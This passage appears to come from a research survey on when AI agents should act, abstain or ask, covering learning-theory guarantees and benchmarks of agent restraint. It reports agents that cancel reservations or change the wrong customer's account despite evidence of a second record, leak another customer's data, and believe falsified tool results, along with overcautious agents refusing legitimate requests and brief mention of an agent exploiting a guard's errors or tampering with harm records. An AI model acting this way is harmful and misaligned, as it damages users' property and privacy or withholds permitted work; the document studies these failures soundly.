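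Rivest and Sloan assume that the cases come from one fixed distribution, which is often false for an agent because its own actions change what it sees next. Li, Littman and Walsh drop this assumption in *Knows What It Knows* (2008). In their framework, usually called KWIK, an opponent picks the true hypothesis from the class and then picks the inputs one at a time. For each input, the learner must either give an answer within ε of the truth or output "I don't know", in which case it observes the outcome, perhaps with noise. A single inaccurate answer makes the whole run a failure, and the probability of failure must be at most δ. The number of "I don't know"s must stay below a fixed bound, ideally polynomial.

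The motivating example for KWIK learning is a traveller choosing among three routes. Each road's cost is a weighted sum of three features, and the traveller doesn't know the weights. The traveller takes the middle route and finds that a road with features (1, 1, 1) costs 3 and a road with features (1, 0, 0) costs 1. An ordinary learner might fit the weights 1, 1 and 1 to these data. It would then stay on the middle route forever, at a cost of 13, although the top route costs 12. A KWIK learner subtracts one observed cost from the other and works out that (0, 1, 1) must cost 2, whatever the individual weights are. It also recognises that the data don't determine the cost of (0, 0, 1), a road on the top route, so the traveller tries that route.

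For a finite class H and noise-free data, the version-space learner outputs "I don't know" at most |H| − 1 times, since the observation that follows each one rules out at least one hypothesis. In Li and colleagues' example, one of a bar's regulars starts a fight whenever he is there, unless another regular, the peacemaker, is there too. With ten regulars, there are 90 possible pairs of troublemaker and peacemaker, so the owner has to say "I don't know" on at most 89 evenings and can predict the rest, although there are 1,024 possible groups of customers. Noise makes learning slower. For a coin, 738 tosses are enough to learn the probability of heads to within 0.05 with 95% confidence.

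In *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) return to random data and ask how much a learner can answer if it must never be wrong. A selective classifier's coverage is the share of cases it answers, and its risk is its error rate on those cases. The paper proves that no rule with guaranteed zero risk can have higher coverage than the version-space rule, which answers only when all hypotheses consistent with the data agree. If two such hypotheses disagree on a case, the data can't distinguish them, so any answer is wrong under one of them. Moses's knowledge of preconditions principle rests on the same reasoning. El-Yaniv and Wiener point out that the best rule therefore differs from the confidence-score threshold that most systems use.

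For a finite class and m random examples, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ,

*coverage ≥ 1 − (1/m) × (|H| × ln 2 + ln(1/δ)).*

With a class of 100 hypotheses, about 7,230 examples are enough to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that the learner answers 99% of cases and is never wrong. About 760 would be enough if it answered every case and could be wrong on 1% of them. The gap grows with the number of hypotheses, |H|, because the first bound contains |H| and the second only its logarithm. El-Yaniv and Wiener show that, for some classes and distributions, the first bound can't be improved much.

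All these guarantees depend on the true hypothesis being in the learner's class. If it isn't, a KWIK learner should still stay within its limit on "I don't know"s, but its answers need not be accurate, so it stops asking and may keep giving wrong answers. It discovers the problem only if a label empties the version space. *Agnostic Selective Classification* (Wiener and El-Yaniv, 2011) shows that a learner that may abstain on some cases can match the best hypothesis in its class. That can be a poor standard, since the fan agent's best available hypothesis also treats 0.8 as safe.

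### When the learner must abstain almost always

Suppose that exactly one of 1,024 commands wipes the disk, and the agent has no idea which. Any command it hasn't asked about could be the dangerous one, so it may have to ask 1,023 times before it is certain. Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum use this kind of class in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* to show how many questions a learner may need to ask if it must never guess wrong. A learner that guesses "harmless" every time makes only one mistake, but here that mistake wipes the disk.

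The same happens with rules of the form "safe if conditions A, C and F all hold". With n possible conditions, a learner that is allowed to guess makes at most n + 1 mistakes, but a KWIK learner may have to output "I don't know" on the order of 2^(n/2) times.

Sayedi and colleagues show how much allowing a few mistakes reduces the number of times a learner must answer "I don't know". With one mistake allowed, the learner counts the hypotheses on each side. If the smaller side has fewer than √|H|, it goes with the majority, and otherwise it answers "I don't know". Each "I don't know" eliminates at least √|H| hypotheses, so there are at most √|H| such answers before the first mistake. The mistake leaves fewer than √|H| hypotheses, which the strict rule can then handle. For a million hypotheses, the worst case falls from 999,999 "I don't know" answers to about 2,000, and to about 300 with two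 mistakes allowed. Allowing mistakes is reasonable for sorting mail, but for an action that nobody can undo, it gives up the guarantee against mistakes that the method was meant to provide.

When the hypothesis class is infinite, even random data may not help. El-Yaniv and Wiener give an example in which points lie on two arcs that bulge towards each other, and the learner must separate the arcs with a straight line. This is easy for an ordinary learner. But a new point on either arc lies beyond the straight line through its seen neighbours, so some line that classifies every seen point correctly puts the new point on the wrong side. The version-space learner therefore has to abstain on every new point, no matter how many examples it has seen.

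That distribution is artificial. If the data come from a mixture of bell-shaped clusters, El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that the same learner's coverage approaches 100%. They also give a practical way to run it without listing the hypotheses. The learner adds the new point to the data with the label "yes" and checks whether a straight line still separates the labels, then does the same with "no". If a line separates them in both cases, the learner abstains.

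### A cautious bound on the chance of harm

A version space doesn't suit hypotheses that only give probabilities, because even unlikely data rarely contradict them outright. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) instead keep a set of plausible theories and judge actions by the most pessimistic one. They compare the set to a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory. If only that member predicts harm, a vote would overrule the warning, so the committee is safe if it acts on the highest estimate of harm that any member gives.

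Some members are much less plausible than others, so the committee needs a rule for whom to ignore. Start with a prior probability for each theory and update it on the data by Bayes' rule. Rank the theories from most to least probable, and choose a small number α. A theory stays in the set if its probability is at least α times the total probability of itself and every theory ranked above it. Here is an example with α = 0.01:

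| Theory | Probability given the data | In the set? | Chance of harm from the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.700 | yes | 0.001 |
| B | 0.200 | yes | 0.01 |
| C | 0.095 | yes | 0.3 |
| D | 0.005 | no | 0.9 |

The probability-weighted average chance of harm is about 0.036, so a guard that applied a limit of 0.05 to this average would allow the action. The cautious guard uses the highest chance in the set, 0.3, and blocks the action.

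*Theorem: if α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true chance of harm never exceeds the highest chance in the set.*

The proof shows that the true theory is likely to stay in the set. Its probability can fall through bad luck, but one divided by that probability does not rise on average. A positive quantity like this reaches 1/δ times its starting value with probability at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory always keeps at least δ times its prior probability. This is more than α, which is enough to stay in the set because the probabilities add up to at most 1. The data don't have to be independent or come from a fixed distribution. If they are independent, the designer can, after enough observations, simply use the single theory with the highest product of probability and predicted harm, although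 the theorem doesn't specify in general how many observations are enough.

Bengio and colleagues tested these guards on a simulated machine with ten levers. The agent can see each lever's features but doesn't know which ones raise the reward. Each pull gives a random reward, which is higher on average the more of those features the lever has. If a reward is too high, the machine explodes, killing the agent. A run lasts at most 25 pulls. Over 10,000 runs, a guard with α near 0 blocked almost everything, so the agent rarely died but collected little reward. With α near 1, the guard blocked little and the agent often died. At values in between, it did about as well as a guard that uses the average, sometimes a little better and sometimes worse. Even a guard that used the true chance of harm allowed many deaths when its limit was 0.1, because 25 pulls at that risk are fatal 93% of the time.

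The theorem requires the true theory to have a prior probability above zero, and the designer needs a rough idea of that probability to choose α. If the true theory is missing and the data are independent, the probability moves to the theories closest to the truth in relative entropy, meaning those that predict the observations best on average. These theories can predict ordinary days very well and still be wrong about a rare disaster. If none of the fan agent's theories includes the vibration, even the most pessimistic one may predict that 0.8 is safe.

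Caution does help in one case that data alone can't settle. The theories "harm has occurred" and "the system has recorded harm" predict the same observations as long as the recording works. If α is small enough, both stay in the set. An agent that heeds the more pessimistic one could then avoid tampering with the record, provided the true theory counts tampering as harm.

Nobody can compute these probabilities exactly for a realistic set of theories, so a neural network would have to estimate them. Bengio and colleagues list this as an open problem, along with the danger that the agent proposing the actions learns to exploit the network's errors.

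### Asking for help before an irreversible mistake

The agent in the lever experiment learns about danger by pulling levers. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) is about an agent that can ask a mentor instead. At each step the agent sees an input and either acts or asks the mentor, who shows what he would do. Every action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe. The agent never observes these chances, but their product over all T steps is its overall chance of surviving. Its regret is the mentor's overall chance minus its own, and the aim is for both the regret and the share of steps on which it asks to go to zero as T grows.

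In general, if the share of steps on which the agent asks its mentor for help goes to zero, the worst-case regret goes to 1, so in the worst case the agent is almost sure to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would have avoided. Suppose that the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, divided into 10,000 sections, and that knowing which of two actions is right in one section tells the agent nothing about the others. Suppose also that each wrong action has an average risk of catastrophe of 1 in 40,000. An agent that has asked in only a few hundred sections has to guess in the rest, where it is wrong about half the time. Over a million steps it makes about 500,000 mistakes, and its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 4 in a million.

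Plaut and colleagues escape this result with two main assumptions. One is that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. Either the class has to be learnable even when an opponent picks the inputs, or the inputs have to be spread out, with no small region getting too much of the probability. The fan's single boundary meets the second condition. The other assumption is local generalization, which means that advice carries over to similar cases:

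*the action the mentor chose for x′, taken at x, costs at most L × (distance from x to x′) compared with his action for x.*

Their algorithm keeps a weight for each policy in the class, or in a finite approximation of it, and updates the weights by asking the mentor at randomly chosen steps. On other steps, it picks a policy at random according to the weights and checks whether the mentor has chosen that policy's action for some nearby input. If he hasn't, the agent asks him what to do. This check limits the harm from each mistake, while the weights limit how many mistakes the agent makes.

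Unlike the version-space learner, which waits until it knows the right action, this agent acts when a mistake would do little harm. The total risk goes to zero, but slowly if inputs have many dimensions. Ignoring logarithms, the bound on regret after T steps shrinks like T^(−1/(2n+1)) for n dimensions. Making the bound ten times smaller takes a thousand times as many steps with one dimension, and 10^21 times as many with ten.

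If the mentor's policy is missing from the class, the check still keeps each mistake small, but nothing limits the number of mistakes, and small risks add up as they did in the 10,000 sections. If local generalization fails, one mistake in a familiar-looking case can be fatal. The fan's vibration is close to such a failure, because 0.77 is safe and 0.78 destroys the fan. Plaut and colleagues show that without some such assumption the agent may have to avoid every mistake, which they prove is impossible even for simple classes and spread-out inputs. The agent also does no better than its mentor. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better not to build the application if nobody can supply a mentor who is almost always safe.

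Their model leaves out the reward an agent might earn. It also compares the agent with the mentor on the same sequence of inputs, so the agent's regret doesn't count the harm of an action that leads to worse situations later. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) accounts for both. It gives an algorithm for environments with infinitely many states and no resets, and shows that regret and the number of questions both grow more slowly than the number of steps. Regret here means lost reward, so the average loss per step goes to zero. This guarantee still rules out reckless learning, since an agent that made a fatal mistake early on would lose all the reward it could have earned afterwards.

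## Requiring evidence to be seen before the act

A version-space learner acts only where its data settle the question, but someone has to supply a class of hypotheses that includes the truth. An agent built on a language model rarely has such a class; it has tools, a conversation, and a model that may treat almost anything as settled. The fourth view of the test requires the agent to have made observations that settle the condition before it acts, regardless of what the model treats as settled. Anyone who reads the log should be able to point to those observations. The folder agent may delete if it has compared the files with the backup and they match, but not because it has concluded, however confidently, that a backup must exist.

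The rule works for any model, needs no calibrated probabilities, and leaves a record that ordinary code can check.

### The look-or-ask standard

*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the most exact version of this requirement. It starts from presupposition, the linguistic term for what a sentence takes for granted. "Cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva" takes for granted that exactly one reservation fits, while "Delete the folder 'Q3 Drafts'. It is empty" openly states that the folder is empty. Listeners usually accept both kinds of claim unless somebody objects. For an agent, a tool result can serve as the objection, for example if a search returns two matching reservations or the folder's record shows one item.

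Let σ be the set of states that could have produced everything the agent has observed, and let φ be the set of states in which a claim is true. The evidence settles the claim if σ ⊆ φ, refutes it if σ and φ don't overlap, and otherwise leaves it open. The states in σ are the possible worlds the agent can't rule out, so σ ⊆ φ means the same as K φ.

*An act is licensed if every claim behind it is settled, resolved or disclosed before the user loses the chance to object.*

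- Settled: the agent's observations show that the claim is true.
- Resolved: the agent asked the user about the claim, and the user either decided it in favour of the act or authorized the act as it stands.
- Disclosed: the agent told the user about the doubt while the act could still be undone.

If a read-only call can settle the claim, the agent should make it; otherwise, it should ask. Similarly, under American agency law, a human agent who should realize that an instruction has conflicting interpretations ordinarily has no authority to act on it.

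Only the first of the three routes guarantees that the claim is true, because a user can answer wrongly and a disclosed doubt can turn out to be justified. This standard is weaker than a guard with K, but an agent limited to K would be unable to act whenever its tools couldn't determine whether the claim was true.

### When no lookup can tell one record from two

If the search returns only the first match, its result looks the same whether Sophia Silva has one reservation or two. Zhao and colleagues call two situations observationally equivalent if, whatever has happened so far, every read the agent is allowed to make returns each possible result with the same probability in both.

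*Theorem: in two observationally equivalent situations, any agent has the same probability of acting before it asks its first question.*

The proof is by induction on the agent's steps. The agent chooses its next move from the transcript so far. If the transcripts have the same probabilities in both situations, so do the next move and the result of the next read. The transcripts therefore keep the same probabilities until the agent either asks or acts. Moses's proof of the knowledge of preconditions principle uses the same idea, which here extends to agents that choose at random.

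If the two situations are only similar, the agent's probabilities of acting in them can differ by at most the total variation distance between the transcripts, which is the largest difference between the probabilities the two situations give to the same set of transcripts. If that distance is 0.05, an agent that acts 90% of the time when there is one record acts at least 85% of the time when there are two.

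The result also limits what extra checks can do. A line in the prompt, a second model that reviews the plan and a gate in front of the action all rely on the same transcript. If such a check makes the agent 30 percentage points less likely to act when there are two reservations, it has the same effect when there is only one. To tell the two cases apart, the agent needs a new question or a new kind of read.

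### Experiments with a second record

Zhao and colleagues wrote 16 task templates in 14 domains. Each is an instruction that names a record, like the one about Sophia Silva. The agent gets a search tool, a tool that opens a record, one irreversible action, and a system prompt that states only the agent's role. The researchers tested 36 agents based on earlier models, and three newer models on selected conditions, with about 80 runs per agent in each condition. The table shows how often the agents acted.

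| Matching records | What the search returns | 36 earlier agents | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the record | 80% | 100% | 96% | 98% |
| 2 | the first record only | 79% | 100% | 93% | 96% |
| 2 | the first record; the tool's description mentions the limit | 84% | 38% | 81% | 68% |
| 2 | the first record and a note that others may match | 79% | 3% | 14% | 9% |
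| 2 | the first record and a count of two | 54% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | both records | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A count of two matching reservations and a list of the two both rule out the claim that only one fits, so under the possible-worlds definition an agent shown either knows the claim is false. But the earlier agents acted far more often when shown the count than when shown the list. Most could report the number correctly when asked for it in a separate run, and many mentioned it in their reasoning before cancelling anyway.

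Agents that opened the second record usually did not act. The earlier agents acted in 8.4% of the runs in which they had opened it and in 73.9% of the others. Since the agents chose whether to look, part of this gap may reflect how cautious they already were. More reasoning seems to help. When gpt-oss-120b moved from low to high reasoning effort, the share of runs in which it opened the second record rose from 8% to 95%, and the share in which it acted fell from 95% to 3%. The three newer models opened every record that a search had counted.

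When a second record exists but nothing signals it, the newer models act almost as often as when there is only one. Zhao and colleagues say that this condition tests the interface more than the agent, because the tool's description reads as if the tool lists everything. A note that other records may match made the newer models cautious, but they then acted in at most 13% of runs even when there was only one record. The note is the same in both cases, so it can't help an agent tell them apart.

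In a second set of tasks, the user says that a record is empty, as with the "Q3 Drafts" folder. Of the 31 earlier agents tested, 27 acted reliably when this was true. When it was false, those 27 acted in 28% of runs if the tool counted the contents and 29% if it listed them, so here a count worked as well as a list. But when the user added "There is only one" to the request about a reservation, 18 agents that act reliably on one record acted on a count of two in 78% of runs, up from 65%. One reading is that earlier agents check claims about the record they are going to change and trust claims about any other record they can't see.

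### The wrong customer's account

Zhao and colleagues then changed tau-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers. Its retail lookup takes a name and a zip code and returns the first customer who matches. For 87 tasks, they added a second customer with the requester's name and zip code. Thirteen earlier agents ran these tasks with several versions of the lookup. In the runs below, the simulated user knows their own street.

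| What the lookup returns | Agent changes the wrong account | Agent reveals the other customer's data | Task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The only customer, with no second one added | not possible | not possible | 66.0% |
| The first match, when that is the other customer | 25.8% | 92.0% | 11.8% |
| Every match | 4.2% | 30.1% | 54.9% |
| Every match, with the street partly masked | 0.9% | 7.6% | 64.5% |
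| No account until the user's street matches one (street check) | 0% | 0% | 66.5% |

With the masked lookup, agents read both addresses aloud to find out which customer they were serving. In 64% of the conversations where this could be checked, they named the other customer's street, which the table does not show. The street check avoids this because it never shows the agent the other account. Its two zeros follow from its design, provided that the user is truthful and knows the street, but the experiment also showed that agents still completed as many tasks as with one customer. Anyone who knows a customer's street could pass this check, so a real service would also need to authenticate its users.

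Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol had never acted on a counted second reservation. They changed the wrong account in 18 of 80 conversations with the original lookup, and in none with the lookup that returns every match. Even these better models made the error with the original lookup because nothing they could read pointed to a second customer.

### Actions whose purpose is to gain evidence

The street check works because the answer distinguishes the two accounts. In *Before Agents Decide*, Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan (2026) argue that designers should plan for such steps. They borrow a distinction from the cognitive scientists David Kirsh and Paul Maglio. A pragmatic action advances the task, while an epistemic action uncovers information or makes it easier to use. Turning one face of a Rubik's Cube is pragmatic, and turning the whole cube to see its other sides is epistemic. An agent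 that can see only one face can't work out the hidden colours by thinking longer.

They describe three kinds of epistemic action, and the folder agent could use all of them. It can acquire evidence by opening the backup. It can transform evidence by sorting two long lists of files into the same order, so that a missing file stands out. It can also probe, which means creating a situation that reveals something. For example, it could restore one file to find out whether the backup can be read at all, which existing records may not show.

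Decision theory has a standard rule for when to stop looking. Another look is worthwhile if

*expected value of deciding after the look − cost of the look > value of deciding now.*

*Before Agents Decide* accepts this rule but points out that it can only rank the actions an agent has. If the only tool is a search that returns the first match, even a perfect calculation won't let the agent see the second. The paper reports no experiment of its own, but the retail results fit its argument well.

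### Whether agents wait for the evidence

Good tools don't help if the agent acts before using them. Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence to Action*, built SafeActBench to find out how often this happens. It has 656 cases in six domains, including customer service, law and finance, and healthcare:

- In 86 cases, the agent only judges whether a proposed action should go ahead, be blocked or wait.
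- In 175, it must investigate and then leave things as they are.
- In 131, it must take exactly one action.
- In 264, it must take several actions, some of which depend on the results of others.

For each action, the designers list the facts the agent must establish first. A program replays the log and checks that each fact came from a suitable source and is about the right object. If the task is to refund charge C2, reading that charge C1 was for $49.99 doesn't establish the amount of C2, even if the two amounts are equal. An agent that makes the correct refund without the evidence fails the case.

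Lin and colleagues tested five models, each with two harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools). Overall success ranged from 38% to 67%. Most combinations scored above 90% when they only had to judge a proposed action, but none scored above 61% on the single-action cases. When agents acted in those cases, they did so before the evidence was complete 37% to 67% of the time. Once they had all the evidence, nine of the ten combinations took the right action at least 93% of the time, so the main weakness was in gathering evidence and waiting for it.

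In a further test, Lin and colleagues made one decisive record unavailable in 43 cases. Three combinations of model and harness still acted in 66 of 129 runs. In 65 of those 66, the agent had called the tool that should have returned the record, although this doesn't prove that it noticed the record was missing before it acted. Telling the agents in a system message that missing evidence doesn't imply safety had no clear effect. Oddly, they acted much less often, in 22 of 129 runs, when the requester assured them that the missing record had been checked and was satisfactory. They responded more to a claim that conflicted with what they saw than to the missing record.

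*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests restraint more broadly, with 263 pairs of tasks. In one task of each pair, the agent should do what the user asks. The other task differs by one change, such as a missing detail, a failed tool or two conflicting records, and the agent should refuse or ask. A pair counts only if the agent gets both tasks right, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the 17 models, with 59.5% of pairs right, and the average was 45.7%. On average, the models handled 80.6% of the tasks they should do but held back on only 59.1% of those they shouldn't.

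In some tasks the reason to stop appears only during the work. In 74% of the cases where an agent failed to hold back on these tasks, it had already seen that reason in a tool result. Several models cancelled a flight before noticing that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. The 17 models don't include the three newer ones that did so well with a counted reservation. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was in both experiments, opened every counted second record and almost never acted, yet it got only a third of the *AgentAbstain* pairs about ambiguous actions right. A model that holds back under one kind of doubt evidently won't always hold back under another.

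### Checks that run outside the model

If agents ignore evidence they have seen, a designer can have ordinary code do the checking. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) tests a verifier that inspects each shell command before it runs. The verifier checks whether the shell can parse the command, whether the program exists, and whether each option appears in the program's help text. The test set has 1,986 valid commands and 7,944 invalid ones, covering 482 programs.

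The verifier caught 95.8% of the invalid commands and wrongly flagged 10.0% of the valid ones. The first two checks caught half the errors and can't raise false alarms, because they use the shell's own parser and program search, which determine whether a command can run. All 198 false alarms came from the third check, where the verifier had missed a real option in the help text. When the verifier withheld judgment on one ambiguous type of option, the false alarm rate fell to 7.0% and it caught just as many errors.

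However, this verifier checks only whether a command is well formed, so a command that deletes the only copy of a folder can pass all three checks. Althoubi says the verifier doesn't check whether the intended change is right, and assumes that any mistakes the agent makes are honest and that the executor doesn't bypass the verifier.

Evidence can also go out of date before the agent acts on it. In a second experiment, Althoubi tested edits to program files. Edits that specified line numbers silently corrupted the file in 99.1% of trials when the file had shifted by one line since the agent read it. Edits that quoted the exact text to replace never silently changed the wrong place. Quoting the text in effect repeats the observation at the moment of acting, so when the text no longer matched, the edit failed and the agent could read the file again.

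### What vouches for the tool

The fourth view relies on evidence from tools instead of the model's conviction, so σ is only as reliable as the account of what the tools do. Zhao and colleagues work out σ from how each lookup actually behaves, but the agent knows only the description. If the description leaves out that the search returns just the first match, the agent rules out the world with two reservations, which may be the actual one. The learned model that treated "done" as proof of a backup made the same mistake.

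Zhao and colleagues surveyed 418 lookup tools, many of them wrappers that connect agents to existing services. Among the wrappers and toolkits that limit how many results they return, 40% (85 tools) don't indicate that there may be more. In 73 of those 85, the underlying service did indicate this, but the wrapper left it out. Most of these tools return at least ten results, so if two customers had the same name, both would still appear. A tool can also return stale or corrupted results, which an agent may accept.

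The agent could check the tool with another tool, but that one can be wrong too. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, work out how far an imperfect check can take an agent. Their example is a delivery address that an agent stored sixty days ago. Suppose that the address is wrong with probability 0.28 and that a check gives the right answer 95% of the time. By Bayes' rule, a confirmed address is still wrong with probability 0.02. Let the cost of not sending the parcel be 1, and suppose that the check is free. The best policy depends on the loss if the parcel goes to the wrong address:

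| Loss if the address is wrong | Best policy | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Below about 1.1 | send without checking | sending is better even if a check disputes the address |
| Between about 1.1 and 50 | check, and send if the address is confirmed | the result changes the decision |
| Above about 50 | don't send, and don't check | even a confirmed address is too risky |

Wang and colleagues prove that any single imperfect check has such an upper limit. A second independent check would raise the limit to about 930 in this example but wouldn't remove it. With a perfect check there is no limit, as long as the check uses few enough resources. Requiring that observations *settle* a condition amounts to assuming a perfect check. For any other tool, the designer has to go back to testing degrees of belief against a threshold set by the stakes.

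Defenders can reply that a tool is more trustworthy than a model's conviction, because a lookup is usually a short piece of fixed code that people can read, test on known cases, and repair once for every agent that uses it. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the protocols connecting agents to tools include a standard field that marks a result as partial. The defenders' reply is good for a database search but poor when the tool is itself a learned model, such as a network that reads screenshots or another agent that summarizes a long file.

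Somebody also has to list the claims behind each act, which is a separate difficulty. SafeActBench's designers did this by hand. Wang and colleagues built a gate that finds the claims with a language model and a set of rules. On three kinds of unfamiliar material, it found 92% to 96% of the critical claims but let a harmful action through in 8% to 15% of cases. Claims missing from the list don't get checked, so even if the model no longer determines whether a claim is true, it may still determine which claims matter.

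### The cost of checking

Wang and colleagues also measured the overhead that checks add by running 100 tasks in AppWorld, a set of simulated apps, with both current and outdated memories.

| Policy | Tasks completed | Harmful actions allowed | Safe actions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never check | 35.5% | 19.0% | 100% |
| Always check | 11.0% | 6.3% | 54.7% |
| Check when the result could change the decision and is worth its cost | 28.0% | 7.9% | 70.5% |

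Always checking cut harmful actions by two thirds, but it also cut completed tasks by more than two thirds. The selective policy was almost as safe and kept most of the completed tasks. But on another benchmark, ToolSandbox, always checking raised completion from 68% to 75%.

Needless questions are another drawback. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, one earlier agent, Mistral Large 3, acted on only 8% of requests that had exactly one matching record. The study also tested a prompt that told agents to ask a question when a description fitted several records or a record contradicted the user. With two reservations and a count, the prompt reduced the share of runs in which agents acted from 54% to 9%. But it also made 16 of the 36 agents act on at most a quarter of the requests with one listed match. Only seven agents used it selectively. In the retail tasks, a note and a policy sentence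 about shared names reduced the two newer models' completed tasks from 67 of 80 to 2 of 80, even though there was only one customer. The policy allowed agents to identify such a customer only by email address, and the simulated user didn't have one.

A decision theorist would also object that the look-or-ask standard requires the agent to look or ask even if second matches are extremely rare. In the original tau-bench data, no two of the 500 customers share a name and a zip code. An agent that followed the standard with the original lookup would have had to question every customer it looked up by name and zip code, and none of those questions would have prevented a mistake. The street check answers this objection because the agent asks for a street only when two customers match.

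False alarms add up in the same way. Four fifths of the commands in Althoubi's test set are invalid, which is unlikely to be true of a working agent's commands. If one in a hundred were invalid, the verifier would catch about 96 errors among 10,000 commands and wrongly flag 990 valid ones, or 693 with the more selective setting. Althoubi argues that an agent can recover from a false alarm but not from silent damage. He also proposes that only the two exact checks should block a command, while the third gives a warning. But a warning helps only if the agent heeds it, and many agents cancelled a reservation even after reading that there were two.

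The defenders' best evidence is how the newer models behaved when the search gave a count. These models acted on at least 96% of requests with one listed match and on none with two, so with an informative tool they lost almost nothing by being careful. Where acts can be undone, disclosure might lose even less, because the agent could act at once and mention its doubt afterwards. But when Zhao and colleagues made the act reversible, 11 of the 12 agents that acted on a count mentioned the other match in at most half of those runs, so a designer who relies on disclosure should have ordinary code send the notice.

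## Whether what a learned model takes itself to know is true

Of the four views, only the one in which an outside observer ascribes knowledge makes that knowledge true by definition. The other three rely on accurate probabilities, a suitable hypothesis class or trustworthy tools. An agent with learned parts may lack any of these, so under those three views someone has to test whether the truth axiom holds.

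### What "the model knows p" could mean

*Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) adapts five philosophical definitions of knowledge to language models. It counts a model as believing p if the model gives p high confidence compared with the alternatives. The probability of the sentence alone isn't enough, because most models give a fairly high probability to any grammatical sentence.

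| Definition | The model knows p if | Must p be true? |
|---|---|---|
| True belief | p is true, and the model believes p and everything that follows from it, and nothing that implies p is false | yes |
| Justified belief | p is true, the model believes it, and its reasoning or training data supply a justification | yes |
| Intellectual virtue | p is true, and the model believes it only because it aims at the truth | yes |
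| Useful prediction | the model probably meets the true-belief definition for p and for the relevant consequences of p | only probably |
| Knowledge bank | p is in the model's store of known statements | no |

Fierro and colleagues add in an appendix that their virtue operator doesn't obey the truth axiom, which is hard to square with their definition.

The first three definitions make the truth axiom hold, but an agent can't check for itself that the truth condition is met, because introspection doesn't reveal confident errors. A program can test only the model's confidence, consistency and reasons. Whichever definition we choose, we still don't know how often p is true when the model passes those tests.

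The knowledge-bank definition leaves out truth. On its most extreme reading, a model knows whatever it outputs. Fierro and colleagues advise against it, and in their survey of 105 people, 84% of the philosophers and 57% of the computer scientists disagreed with it. When asked whether the language models of the time had knowledge, 11% of the philosophers and 34% of the computer scientists said yes.

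The definitions can disagree even when p is true. In a small test by Fierro and colleagues, Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered that platypuses are mammals and gave good reasons. It also answered that platypuses lay eggs and that mammals don't. It therefore counts as knowing that platypuses are mammals under the justified-belief definition, but not under the true-belief one, because its other beliefs imply that they aren't.

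Knowledge can also come in degrees. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues measure how well a model knows the answer to a question by the share of pairs of correct and incorrect answers in which it ranks the correct one higher. They use this measure to test whether models encode more facts than they express. If they do, a model can give a false answer even though its internal state favours the true one. A designer therefore must choose whether a guard uses the model's statement, its stated confidence or a measurement of its internal state, since their error rates could differ.

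### Confidence and calibration

The truth axiom allows no exceptions, so a single confident error refutes it for that model. A designer needs to know how often such errors happen and in which situations.

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its success rate, so that 90% of the statements it gives 90% confidence are true. Calibration doesn't make the truth axiom hold, because out of 10,000 statements to which a perfectly calibrated model gives 99% confidence, about 100 are false. But the designer can predict that number and set the confidence threshold accordingly.

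Language models first learn to predict text, then go through post-training, which uses feedback to make their answers more useful. Post-training can damage calibration. In OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the average gap between confidence and accuracy on a set of multiple-choice exam questions rose from 0.007 to 0.074 after post-training. GPT-4 is an old model, and the figures may be very different for current ones, but the increase shows that a designer should measure calibration on the finished model.

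OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two later models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions chosen to be difficult:

| Model | Declined to answer | Right | Wrong | Share of given answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 1% | 24% | 75% | 76% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 52% | 22% | 26% | 54% |

The second model made far fewer errors because it abstained much more often, yet it gave only slightly fewer right answers. OpenAI attributes the difference to the way most tests are scored, which gives credit only for right answers and so rewards guessing. Even so, more than half of the answers the second model gave were wrong. The questions are unusually hard, and a model may answer without being highly confident, so we can't tell from these figures how often a high-confidence answer to an ordinary question is false.

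### Agents that believe a faulty tool

An agent can also acquire false information while it works. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, gave 14 models tool results that the researchers had altered. There were three kinds of task:

- To answer 418 factual questions, agents could search the web. The researchers replaced the right answer in the search results with a false but plausible one, such as the name of a former German chancellor when the question was about the current one.
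- To summarize documents, agents could call a second language model, the sub-agent. The researchers replaced a main claim in its summary, so that in one case a paper about attention became a paper about convolution.
- To solve 300 arithmetic problems, agents could run code. The researchers multiplied or divided each number in the output by a factor of up to 2, and reversed its sign in half the problems.

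The adoption rate is how often the false content appeared in the agent's final answer after a tool had returned it. The override rate is the same figure for items that the model had answered correctly without the tool in at least two of three attempts. These are the averages over the 14 models:

| Tool | Accuracy without the tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7% | 68.0% | 56.4% |
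| Sub-agent | 28.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code executor | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% |

Agents adopted false results from every tool more than a third of the time, but only with these plausible errors. The rate fell to 12.6% when a search returned an unrelated answer, such as "11" for the name of the German chancellor, and to 24.5% when the arithmetic was wrong by a factor of between 2 and 101.

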